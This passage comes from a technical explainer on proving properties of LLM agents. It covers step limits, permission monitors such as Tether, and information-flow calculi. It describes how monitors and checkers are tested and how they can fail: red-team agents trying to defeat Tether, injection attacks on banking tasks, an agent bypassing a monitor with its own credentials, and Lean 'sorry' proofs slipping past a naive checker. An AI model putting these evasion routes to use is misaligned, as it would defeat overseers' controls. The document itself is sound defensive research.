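By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating such a function converges to the same point from every start. The drafts would then converge on a single answer, with each change at most c times the previous one. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that such a factor exists for a language model. The model's output is also random, so a round is not a fixed function of the draft.

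The project's own measurements also contradict it. A contraction would make the distance fall in every round of every run, but the distance fell in every round in only about 5% of runs. It did trend downward on average, and 5% is more than chance would give, since five numbers in random order are strictly decreasing only once in 120 times. These results support a tendency to settle down, which Shrivastava now states as a conjecture.

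### The proof

Shrivastava kept the theorem that the loop halts within the limit for any input and any sequence of drafts, including drafts chosen by an adversary. The proof uses a ranking function, which assigns a natural number to each state of a loop and decreases with every pass, so its starting value limits the number of passes. The number of steps left in the first section's example is a ranking function.

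Here the ranking function is the limit minus the round number. With a limit of six it takes the values 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the limit rule stops the loop at 0. The other stopping rules can only end the run sooner. The proof does not depend on what the drafts contain, so the theorem still holds if the model is always wrong and always confident. It therefore passes the substitution test from the first section.

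A semantic distance that fell at every step would still not prove that the loop stops, because a real number can keep falling without ever reaching a given threshold. For example, distances of 0.10, 0.09, 0.085 and so on, approaching 0.08, would never trigger a rule that requires 0.06.

In the simplified listing of the published code, the instruction to continue in round 1 comes before the check on the limit. If the limit is one round, the function therefore returns "continue" when it should return "stop". The full algorithm still stops, because it calls this function inside a `for` loop that runs from 1 to the limit. The theorem is true of the whole program, but the written proof relies on the wrong line for this one case. A developer who put only the listing inside a `while True` loop would get two rounds with a limit of one.

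Shrivastava's project, the Semantic Halting Problem, takes its name from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually halts. A developer can still prove that one particular program halts, and here the developer has written the program with a step limit so that it does. It remains unknown whether the same agent would have finished without the limit.

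### What stopping early saved

Shrivastava tested the rules on 60 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters served as writer, critic and judge. For each question, Shrivastava generated all six rounds once and then worked out where each rule would have stopped, so every rule was applied to the same drafts. The baseline, always running six rounds, had an average quality score of 0.670.

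| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule and limit only | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All the rules | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best-scoring draft, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, although the scores were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02. The full set of rules stopped sooner but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because it had to call the judge in every round. The critic never approved a draft early enough to end a run before round six.

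A lower fixed limit did better than either. A limit of three rounds saved more than the distance rule at the same quality, and stopping after the first draft took the least computation and gave the best results of the practical choices. HotpotQA answers are short, and one draft is often enough, so Shrivastava suggests long-form writing as a fairer test. On this evidence, a developer with this kind of task would gain most by changing the limit from six to one.

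### Every call must return

As with the customer-service agent, the proof holds only if every call returns. Liu (2026) states this condition explicitly in *λ_A*. λ_A is a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language built from functions. Its basic operations include model calls, tool calls and limited loops. Liu uses it to define precisely what the configuration files in which developers describe agents mean.

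A loop with limit n is written fix_n. With a limit of 0, it returns its input. With a larger limit, it runs the body of the loop once and lets the body call fix_(n−1). Liu proves that the loop ends after at most n passes, provided that every model call and tool call ends. The proof is by induction. The claim is true for 0, and if it is true for n − 1, it is true for n, because the larger limit adds only one pass. The bound also assumes that the body calls the loop again at most once per pass, as an ordinary agent does. If the body called it twice, the run would still end, but it could take up to 2ⁿ − 1 passes, which is 255 for a limit of eight.

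Liu verified the theory in Coq, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. The Coq version treats every call as a function that always returns a value, and Liu concedes that real services may break this assumption through timeouts and rate limits. Developers can make the assumption true by giving every call a deadline, after which the code abandons the call and records a failure. The deadline has to be in the controller's code or in the library that makes the call, because an instruction in the prompt to answer quickly would not enforce it.

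A step limit also limits cost if each call has a maximum price. In Liu's theorem on cost, the limit is the product of the two. For one research agent with a limit of 20 steps, each with a model call and a tool call, the predicted maximum was 40 calls and the agent used 15. But the price per call needs its own limit, because an agent that adds every result to its history sends a longer prompt each time.

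### Limits inside limits

The limit must also cover the whole feedback path, meaning every route by which the result of one step can cause another. Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent with a cap on its turns inside a larger loop that evaluates the result and calls the agent again. The cap limits the turns within each call but doesn't limit how many times the loop calls the agent.

The same thing can happen to the customer-service agent, which makes at most eight model calls per run. Suppose the company adds a second model that reviews each answer before the customer sees it and sends rejected answers back to the agent. Each rejection starts a new run with the counter at zero, so if the reviewer never approves an answer, the system runs forever, even though the proof that each run stops is still correct.

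If the company allows at most five reviews, the agent can make 5 × 8 = 40 calls and the reviewer five, for a total of 45. If the network library makes up to three attempts at each call, the total can reach 135 requests. With a deadline of 60 seconds per request, a customer could wait two and a quarter hours, not counting the searches, even though each limit looked modest.

The ranking function 9 × (reviews left) + (steps left) still proves that the larger system stops. It falls by one with each agent step. A new round raises the steps left to at most eight but uses up a review, which subtracts nine, so the function falls then too. The proof fails if any code path resets the inner counter without using up a review.

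### Loops that nobody limited

Hou and colleagues looked for missing limits in published agents. They built a program that reads source code, reconstructs the paths along which model or tool calls can repeat, and reports the paths that no effective limit covers. In a study published in July 2026, they applied it to 6,549 repositories of LLM agents written in Python. The program reported 74 loops. The researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six had a limit that the program missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

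The 47 projects are 0.7% of the repositories, but the true share is probably higher because the program missed some loops. The researchers found seven of those when they checked the reports of two other tools. Precision doesn't account for missed loops, since it measures only how many reports were right. "Confirmed" means that people read the code and found no limit, not that they observed the 68 agents running forever.

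Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source platform for building LLM applications. The code calls a model from the company Moonshot and lets it request web searches. In simplified form it reads:

```
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    message, finish_reason = model(messages)
    for call in message.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
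            messages = messages + [message, call.arguments]
        else:
            break
```

Each reply comes with a label called `finish_reason`. When the model has requested a tool, the label is "tool_calls" and the outer loop repeats. For example, if the model requests a search, the code adds the request and its arguments to the history and calls the model again with the longer history. The same thing happens if the model requests another search. The loop ends only when a reply contains no tool request, so the model's replies determine when it stops.

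The `break` exits only the inner loop over tool requests, and the outer loop has no counter or deadline. With a model that always requests a search in place of the real one, nothing in the code would stop the outer loop. The history would probably exceed the model's input limit eventually, and the resulting error might end the run, but only after many calls, each more expensive than the last. Adding a counter to the `while` condition would fix this.

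Of the 68 loops, 26 had an exit that depended on the model in this way, and 28 involved retries that depended on the result of a tool. One project, LiteRAG, keeps asking the model for a plan until the reply has the right format, ignoring the errors in between. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA handles an empty reply by adding the instruction "Respond with a real output" and trying again, without limit. A developer may see such a loop end on the first or second attempt hundreds of times, but this is weak evidence that no rare input will make the model fail in the same way every time.

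Liu analysed 663 agent configurations from GitHub and found six ways to stop the loop. Two are counters, one for iterations (in 86 configurations) and one for rounds of conversation. The others are a phrase in the model's output that signals the end, completion logic inside the framework, end points in a workflow graph, and a setting that prevents the agent from delegating. Liu describes all six as functionally equivalent because each ends the loop and returns the current state.

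Methods for stopping a loop differ in what they guarantee. A counter works with any model, but a closing phrase works only if the model writes it. A workflow graph without cycles ends because each step shortens the longest path still ahead, and the length of that path is the ranking function. Forbidding delegation removes one way for work to repeat, but others remain.

In a separate check of 835 configurations, Liu's tool found no way of stopping in 88, and in 95 it found only a limit that cuts the loop off. The 88 are about 10.5% of the configurations, far more than the 0.7% from the repository scan, but the two figures measure different things. Liu's tool read only the configuration files, and developers often put the missing settings in the accompanying code. Liu checked 50 of the tool's other error reports by hand and found 23 to be false for that reason, but estimates that fewer than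 5% of the reports about stopping are false.

### A retry limit and an assumed contraction

Two papers from 2026 present a theorem that their system terminates, but the proofs have very different bases. *MultiVis-Agent* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws charts from databases. A coordinator chooses each step and calls one of three specialised agents, which write database queries, write chart code or evaluate the result. The coordinator's loop ends when the task is complete, when errors exceed a limit, or after ten iterations. The proof is the same counting argument, with a limit of ten. A companion theorem bounds the time for error recovery by the maximum number of retries times the maximum duration of one attempt, so it too assumes that every attempt ends.

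The theorem's limit of ten iterations applies only to the coordinator. Each specialised agent has its own loop, which Lu and colleagues also cap at ten. If every step takes one model call, a run can therefore include ten calls by the coordinator and 100 by the other agents, or 110 in total. That limit is still guaranteed for any model, but it is eleven times the ten calls a reader might budget for.

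Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, prove that a discussion between several agents ends quickly. Each agent gives a probability to every candidate answer. The controller measures their disagreement D by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the agents' entropies. D is zero when the agents agree exactly, and the discussion ends when D stays below a threshold ε. The proposition assumes that, whatever has happened so far, the expected disagreement after the next round is at most κ times the present one, for some κ < 1. By induction,

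E[D after t rounds] ≤ κᵗ × (initial D).

The expected disagreement therefore falls below ε after about ln(initial D/ε) / ln(1/κ) rounds. With an initial disagreement of 0.5, a threshold of 0.05 and κ = 0.7, this takes seven rounds, and halving the threshold adds about two more. The expected disagreement is an average over runs, so some runs will take longer. To be at least 95% sure that D is below the threshold at a given round, the proof's method requires 15 rounds.

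All of this depends on the contraction, which the controller's code does not enforce. If two agents give different answers with complete certainty in every round, their disagreement stays at ln 2, about 0.69, and the discussion never reaches the threshold. Stopping also doesn't show that the answer is right, because two agents that give the same wrong answer have no disagreement and stop at once.

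Chang and Geng give informal reasons for the assumption, such as that agents who cite the same evidence should move closer together. They also support it with measurements, in which κ was about 0.7 and the condition held in every round of 94% of runs. They acknowledge that it can fail, for example when evidence is contradictory or too thin to settle the question, and that a maximum number of rounds then ensures termination. Their experiments set this maximum at five. With the numbers above, the expected disagreement after five rounds would still be 0.084, so the limit would often end the discussion before disagreement reached the threshold.

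Chang and Geng report that their experiments took two rounds on average, but this only weakly supports the contraction. The main tests on mathematics and causal reasoning used one agent and an auditor, so there was no disagreement between agents to measure. The proposition is correct as a conditional statement and may predict typical running times well, but a developer who needs a guarantee for every run has to use the step limit.

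### Stopping and finishing

A run can end in time without completing its task. When Lu and colleagues tested their system on tasks where the user supplied an example image, it completed 99.58% of them by its own measure, and 94.56% of the chart programs ran without error, but the average quality score was 75.63 out of 100. When they removed their rules, completion fell to 74.48% and the share of programs that ran fell to 65.10%. The rules helped, but Lu and colleagues removed the parameter checks and error handling along with the iteration control, so the results don't show how much the limit contributed.

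In Shrivastava's experiment, choosing the best-scoring draft in hindsight raised the average quality from 0.670 to 0.785. None of the practical rules came close, so knowing when to stop did not help much in choosing which draft to keep. Some of that gap is probably due to noise in the scores, since the judge was a small model. The highest of six noisy scores will exceed their average even if all six drafts are equally good.

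The controller's output at the limit therefore matters. The customer-service agent stops without an answer, which at least avoids a wrong one. Shrivastava's loop returns its latest draft with the reason for stopping. A program that uses the draft but ignores the reason will treat a draft returned because the loop ran out of rounds the same as one the critic approved.

The theorem holds for any finite limit, so it doesn't help in choosing the number. Lu and colleagues chose ten after finding that 95% of successful tasks finished within six iterations. That figure comes from one system on one kind of task, and it may change with the model. Proving that the agent will probably finish within the limit requires an assumption about the model, such as a minimum chance of success on each attempt, which lets us calculate the expected number of attempts. Ending a run early because it looks likely to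 fail requires evidence from past runs that succeeded and failed.

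## Permission rules enforced outside the model

A permission rule, like a step limit, can be written in code that the model's text cannot change. Before each action, a part of the program called a monitor checks the action against the rule and allows or blocks it.

### No payment without approval

Suppose the company lets its customer-service agent pay refunds, on condition that a person approves each one first. The model can request a payment, but only the monitor can make it:

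```
approved = empty set
when a person approves (order, amount):
    add (order, amount) to approved
when the model requests pay(order, amount):
    if (order, amount) is in approved:
        remove it from approved and pay
    else:
        refuse
```

The property to prove is that, for each order and amount, there are never more payments than approvals. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every event. Let A be the number of approvals so far, N the number of payments, and W the number of approvals waiting in the set (0 or 1). The invariant is

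N + W ≤ A.

All three numbers start at zero. An approval raises A by one and W by at most one. A payment raises N by one and lowers W from one to zero, and a refusal changes nothing. So N never exceeds A, however long the run. (The check and the removal must happen as one step, or two simultaneous requests could use the same approval.)

The rule passes the substitution test. Suppose the always-wrong model requests a $500 refund for the wrong order, with a score of 0.99. The monitor does not read the score. It refuses the request because it finds no approval, and it will refuse every time the model repeats the request without approval.

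The proof assumes that approvals come from a person. If the controller accepted the word "APPROVED" in a model's output as approval, as Shrivastava's writing loop does, the substituted model could approve its own payments. A person can also wrongly approve a refund, especially after reading only the agent's summary of the case.

### What blocking can and cannot achieve

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program's steps and can stop the program enforces only safety properties, because it observes only one run, and only the steps taken so far. Whether a run breaks the rule must therefore depend on that run alone. The monitor must stop a run that has broken the rule even if later steps would have corrected the violation. It can only reject a run at some definite step, so every violation must show up after finitely many steps.

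In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this rule by blocking every other action, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. No such monitor can enforce the stronger rule that every customer who pays gets the service. As long as the run continues, the seller could still provide the service, so the monitor can never identify a violation.

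The same limit applies to the rule "every approved refund gets paid", because the model may never request the payment. A deadline of 24 hours would turn this into a safety property, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because it can't stop time from passing. It could enforce a deadline of 20 steps by halting the agent before step 21, but the customer would be left without a refund. The company would do better to have the controller pay as soon as the approval arrives, so that the outcome depends on the payment service instead of the model.

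### Checking a rule table for every score

The payment rule is simple enough to prove by hand. For longer tables of rules, developers can use a solver such as Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints and can often prove that none exist. Suppose a developer rewrites the agent's thresholds as a table:

| Score s | Action |
|---|---|
| s > 0.9 | Send the answer |
| 0.6 ≤ s < 0.9 | Search |
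| s < 0.6 | Defer |

The developer wants every score from 0 to 1 to have an action. To check this, they use Z3 to find a counterexample, a score s in that range that meets none of the three conditions. Z3 returns s = 0.9. A test of a thousand random scores would probably miss this gap, but a model that outputs round numbers would hit it often.

After the developer changes the first row to s ≥ 0.9, the query has no solution. A score outside the last row is at least 0.6. If it is also outside the second row, it is at least 0.9, so the first row covers it. This proves the property for every real-number score, whichever model produces it. A program's score can also be the special value "not a number", which makes all these comparisons false, so the code has to reject that value separately.

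The same kind of query can find a dangerous exception. If a colleague adds a rule that pays refunds under $20 whenever the score is at least 0.95, the developer can ask Z3 to find a case where a payment is made without an approval. Z3 might return a score of 0.99 and an amount of $10. The new rule would grant that payment to the always-wrong model.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a Z3-based framework for rules written in the company's Common Expression Language, because agents now write such rules themselves and can produce ones that pass the existing tests but fail on other inputs. NVIDIA offers a similar prover for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. The tool's guide, *Policy Prover*, explains that Z3 searches for concrete values that would permit something dangerous. For example, one rule might make a folder read-only while another makes part of it writable.

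*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applied Z3 to 174 controllers for a simulated steel mill. A language model wrote each controller as ordinary Python code that chooses how much thinner to roll a slab on each pass. Each controller had 11 specifications, making 1,914 cases to check. Z3 proved 665 and refuted two. The paper's tool tested the other 1,247 on 207 inputs. Of these, 870 concerned five specifications that the tool always tests, such as whether the rolling speed responds to force or temperature. It tested the remaining 377 because it could not translate the code into Z3's language.

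Of the 665 proofs, 522 concern three safety limits, such as never rolling a slab thinner than its target. These proofs succeeded for every controller because the surrounding program permits only reductions within the limits, and Z3 showed that any permitted reduction is safe. The protection therefore came from a rule outside the controllers, as with the payment monitor.

A solver's proof applies to the formula it receives, which may not match the code. An earlier version of the audit tool reported proofs for 63 controllers that a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction. In at least one case, the tool had treated the reduction as a constant because it could not translate the code that computed the reduction. After Siboni and colleagues corrected the tool, it proved this specification for none of the 174 controllers.

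The controller with the best score in the search met all three safety limits but failed to finish five of 42 jobs outside its original range. In one of them, the slab still needed a reduction of 3.400015 mm and the largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm, so the rule for the final pass did not apply. A different rule requested 0.5 mm. The mill does not act on requests below 1 mm, so the slab's thickness did not change and the controller repeated the request until the job timed out. None of the 11 specifications required progress. A specification requiring a reduction of at least 1 mm whenever possible would have caught the fault.

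### Tether's rules with memory

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a rule may let an agent send a report to a website unless the agent has copied confidential data into it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that enforces such rules on agents that run commands on a computer.

A command's effects are often unclear from its text, since a script can read, change and send any number of files. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls (requests to the operating system), while a proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether infers a sequence of abstract actions from this record, using 11 action types, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

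The policy's decisions depend on a security state with three parts, ⟨T, P, σ⟩. The map σ gives a label to every file and network address. T is the combined label of everything the agent has read so far, and P is the agent's privilege level (ordinary user or administrator). In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, a label has a level of confidentiality (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and a level of integrity (Trusted or Untrusted). Combining two labels, written ⊔, keeps the stricter level of each kind, so (Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted).

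Each abstract action changes the state in a fixed way. The most important transitions are these:

- Reading file r changes T to T ⊔ σ(r), because the agent now knows what the file contains.
- Writing to r changes σ(r) to σ(r) ⊔ T, because the new text may draw on anything the agent has read.
- Copying a to b gives b the label of a, combined with the label of b's folder. T stays the same, because the agent has not seen the contents.
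- Uploading a file changes nothing in the state, but the policy checks the labels first.

Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that may upload a public report but not a sensitive inventory:

| Command | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny |

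The first and third commands are identical, so a rule that looks only at the current command must treat them alike. The labels also follow the data through any number of copies, whereas a monitor that keeps only a log of events needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copying steps. With three kinds of copying and chains of up to four copies, that makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns.

### The theorem that Lean checked

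Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, so the monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs use. They first proved four properties of every policy in the language: adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial, a required sub-policy can always veto an action, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the security state unchanged.

The main theorem concerns the specific policy they tested, which has 24 rules. For every initial state and every finite sequence of abstract actions that the policy allows, seven invariants hold. In outline, they are:

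1. Secret data never reaches an agent that starts without any.
2. The agent cannot raise its privileges after reading sensitive, secret or untrusted data.
3. Protected system files stay unchanged, apart from listed exceptions.
4. After reading such data, the agent cannot use most of those exceptions either.
5. Secret data stays on local hosts, and sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services.
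6. No data goes to a blocked host.
7. If there is a list of approved hosts, the agent contacts only those, local hosts and the application's services.

Part of the first proof shows that if the confidentiality of T starts at Sensitive or lower, it stays at Sensitive or lower after any number of actions. Only two actions can change T, reading a file and receiving data from the network, and the policy allows them only if the source is Sensitive or lower. Combining two such labels never gives Secret. The full proof must also show that the labels follow the data as it moves between files. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step.

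The theorem makes no assumption about how the actions are chosen, so it holds for the always-wrong model. The theorem does assume that Tether infers the actions correctly. Tether infers them conservatively, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them.

The evidence for the inference comes from tests. Sistla and colleagues ran randomly generated file operations and compared the resulting decisions with the correct ones. They also had an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash try to defeat the monitor on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed faults in the inference code. The theorem does not cover that code, so it could not have ruled out the earlier failures.

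### Tether's results

In their main tests, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of programming and system administration tasks. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in others it also carried out an attack. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge each action. The model in these tests was Claude Sonnet 5.

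| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode did not reliably enforce the same policy when given it as text, which is good evidence for putting such rules in code. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, which a company might want to block anyway. Another 17 came from searches that opened secret files along with everything else.

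The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether can model every action, which excludes those with background processes or database queries. The current version can block such operations but cannot track data through them. Sistla and colleagues also judge that no formal monitor could catch the harm in 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because recognising it requires understanding the content. For example, an agent might write malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit.

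The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks. Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, Tether would block about 46 harmless runs for each attack it stopped.

### LLMbda and comparisons between runs

Whether an answer reveals a secret depends on what the answer would have been if the secret had been different. Schneider gives information flow as an example of a policy that no monitor can enforce exactly, because a monitor has access to only one run. Labels like Tether's work around this limit by blocking more than necessary. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a theorem that compares runs and covers every agent written in their language, LLMbda.

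LLMbda is a lambda calculus, like Liu's λ_A, with operations for sending text to a model, receiving a reply and running the reply as code. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Anything the program computes from a secret is also labelled secret, including the results of code that the model wrote after reading a secret.

The theorem concerns an observer who can see only values with certain labels, such as public ones. It compares two starting points that differ only in something hidden from this observer, such as a bank balance. For an ordinary program, it would be natural to require that the observer sees the same output in both cases. An agent can't meet this requirement because the model samples its text at random, so the output can differ even when the starting points are identical. The theorem therefore compares the probabilities of the outputs.

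These probabilities can add up to less than one, because some runs never produce a result. A program may loop forever, or the interpreter may stop it when a label check fails, and either event can depend on the secret. The theorem allows this and requires only that the two sets of probabilities be compatible, meaning that the larger probability for each output, summed over all outputs, is at most one.

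Suppose the agent outputs "yes" with probability 0.50 and "no" with probability 0.40 when the balance is high, and each with probability 0.45 when the balance is low. In each case, the other 10% of runs produce no result. The larger probabilities, 0.50 and 0.45, add up to 0.95, so the theorem permits this small difference. It rules out an agent that outputs "yes" 90% of the time in one case and "no" 90% of the time in the other, because the sum would be 1.8.

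If all runs finish, compatibility implies that the two sets of probabilities are equal. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the average probability of getting no result. In the example, the distance is 0.05 and the bound is 0.10. An agent that never produces a result also satisfies the theorem, so proving that the agent stops requires a separate argument, such as a step limit.

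Garby and colleagues proved all this in Lean for any model. They also used Lean to write the interpreter that calls the model, and proved that its results have the probabilities the theory assigns them. This second proof assumes that the model draws each reply from a fixed distribution that depends only on the conversation. That assumption would fail if the provider carried over memories from other conversations.

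Strict labels can make an agent useless, because tasks such as paying a bill require acting on a document from outside. LLMbda therefore has an operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that using it weakens the protection against planted instructions but not the protection of secrets. The damage is small if the data can take only a few values. For example, if a program reduces an email to one of eight categories and relabels only the category, the sender controls at most three bits of the trusted data.

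On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks across three models. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL, an earlier system with similar checks, completed 18 with its checks on and 32 with them off. These samples are small, and the margin of error for the agent's 75% completion rate is about 19 percentage points. With the other two models, removing the relabelling operation lowered completed runs from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26.

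### ProbGuard's predictions

A monitor that blocks the last step before a violation may act too late to be useful. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to intervene earlier by estimating the chance that a run will stay safe. Experts choose yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and uses the frequencies as probabilities. In one example, the robot went from "stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of 16.85%. The states and probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state.

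Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step it returns with probability 0.25, causes an accident with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays away. The chance of an accident before it returns is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 17%. A monitor that requires a 90% chance of staying safe would intervene.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report that re-prompting household agents at such moments reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but left fewer tasks completed than re-prompting did. In driving simulations, warnings preceded violations by up to 15.84 seconds at a threshold that produced no false alarms.

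These probabilities are accurate only if the chain matches the agent's current behavior. If a new model makes the robot return with probability 0.05 instead of 0.25, the true risk rises to 50%, but ProbGuard would still report 17% until someone updated the chain. The states can also omit information that affects the risk. If a rule allows the stove to be unattended for ten minutes and the states do not include how long it has been unattended, the estimated risk is the same after one minute as after nine. More data reduces the sampling error in the transition frequencies but fixes neither problem. Statistical alarms also learn from past runs, so they too require the assumption that new runs resemble the old ones.

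### What a correct proof can miss

The proof of the payment rule assumes that every payment goes through the monitor. If the agent has its own key to the payment service, it can bypass the monitor, and the invariant then covers only the payments that the monitor handles. NVIDIA's design addresses this with a supervisor that runs outside the agent's workload and adds the real credentials to a request only after the checks pass. Schneider adds that the agent must not be able to alter the monitor's state, such as the set of approvals.

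The monitor must also classify each event correctly. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending. A monitor that counts only card refunds as payments will let the agent freely issue store credit, which also costs the company money. In Tether's test policy, a file that no labelling rule covers counts as Public and Trusted, so the theorem does not protect a confidential file that was left out of the rules.

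Finally, the rule has to express what the company meant. "No payment without approval" leaves open who may approve and how long an approval lasts. Approvals in the code above never expire, so the agent could use one a year later, after the company had settled the complaint in some other way, and the proof would still be correct. In Tether's policy, the default blocklist is empty and the default list of approved hosts admits every host, so the sixth and seventh invariants exclude nothing until someone fills in the lists.

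Writing good rules can take a long time. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years to develop. A solver such as Z3 can work out consequences of the rules that the developer had not considered, but the developer has to think of the question. For example, a developer can ask whether the payment rules allow a refund on an approval more than 30 days old, and Z3 will return an example if they do.

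## Retrying until a proof checker accepts

A permission monitor can block a forbidden action, but it can't make an agent produce a correct result. If a program can test results against a specification, the controller can reject bad ones and ask the model to try again:

```
for attempt in 1 to limit:
    result = model(task, feedback)
    accepted, feedback = check(specification, result)
    if accepted: return result
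return "no result"
```

A checker is sound if it accepts only results that meet the specification. With a sound checker, every result this code returns meets the specification. As with the block-planning validator in the first section, this holds even for the always-wrong model, which would use up its attempts without getting a result accepted. The model therefore affects only whether a result arrives and how long it takes.

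A sound checker may still reject results that are right. These mistakes waste attempts but let no errors through.

### What counts as acceptance

The most trustworthy checkers are proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs for them suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects a hallucinated proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also a small program, so there is little code to trust.

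The controller still needs a careful definition of acceptance. In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a proof and the file will compile. Stanford's VeriBench project gives the example of a file that defines addition, passes two tests and states two theorems, one of which is that the function adds correctly. Both proofs are `sorry`, but a controller that accepts any file that compiles would accept this one.

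Anthropic used stricter criteria when a team of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean checked the proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms. A step skipped with `sorry` would have appeared as an extra axiom. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, so the agents could not have proved an easier theorem under the same name.

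### Four waiting times

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, calculate how long retrying takes in a pipeline with four stages. The model writes code, gets it to compile, and proposes invariants for its loops. A solver then checks the logical conditions that remain. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. The model repeats each stage until it succeeds, then moves to the next.

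Let m be the expected number of attempts at one stage. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − δ it fails and leaves the model where it started. So

m = 1 + (1 − δ)m, which gives m = 1/δ.

The number of attempts at a stage follows a geometric distribution, in which the chance of needing exactly k attempts is (1 − δ)^(k−1)·δ. Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the four stages together take 4/δ, or eight attempts when δ = 0.5.

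Dantas and colleagues also derive the formula 4/δ − 3 and treat 4/δ as a conservative upper bound on it. But 4/δ − 3 doesn't fit the pipeline they describe, since at δ = 1 it predicts one attempt for four stages. It would be right if a single attempt could pass through several stages before its first failure. When each attempt covers only one stage, 4/δ is the exact average number of attempts.

They call 4/δ a "hard limit" on cost, but many runs will exceed an average. At δ = 0.5, about 36% of runs need more than eight attempts. The same assumptions allow us to calculate how high a step limit must be for 99% of runs to finish:

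| δ | Region in the paper | Average attempts | Limit for 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Marginal | 40 | 97 |
| 0.3 | Practical | 13.3 | 30 |
| 0.5 | Practical | 8 | 17 |
| 0.6 | Practical | 6.7 | 13 |
| 0.9 | High-performance | 4.4 | 7 |

Dantas and colleagues recommend strict timeouts in the marginal region, where δ is below 0.3. They consider the practical region, from 0.3 to 0.6, best for everyday verification, and the high-performance region, above 0.6, ideal for safety-critical systems. With a sound checker, though, the regions differ only in how many attempts are typically needed, because a result accepted after 90 attempts meets the specification just as well as one accepted after four.

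Dantas and colleagues tested the formula in more than 90,000 simulated trials, with δ between 0.1 and 0.9. Every trial reached the verified state, and the averages closely matched 4/δ. The simulation added up four waiting times drawn from the geometric distribution, so the match confirms the algebra but is not evidence that a real model's attempts follow this distribution.

In its basic mode, the checker, ESBMC, unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and searches for a violation, so it can miss an error that first appears after that many passes. A second technique, k-induction, can extend the result to any number of passes. A controller that needs a guarantee for every run should accept only the extended result.

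### When the chance of success varies

The formula assumes that δ is the same for every task and every attempt. Suppose instead that half the tasks have δ = 0.9 and the other half 0.1. A developer who measures how often the first attempt succeeds will get 0.5 and predict 4/0.5 = 8 attempts per task. The easy tasks take 4/0.9 = 4.4 attempts on average and the hard ones 4/0.1 = 40, so the true average is about 22.

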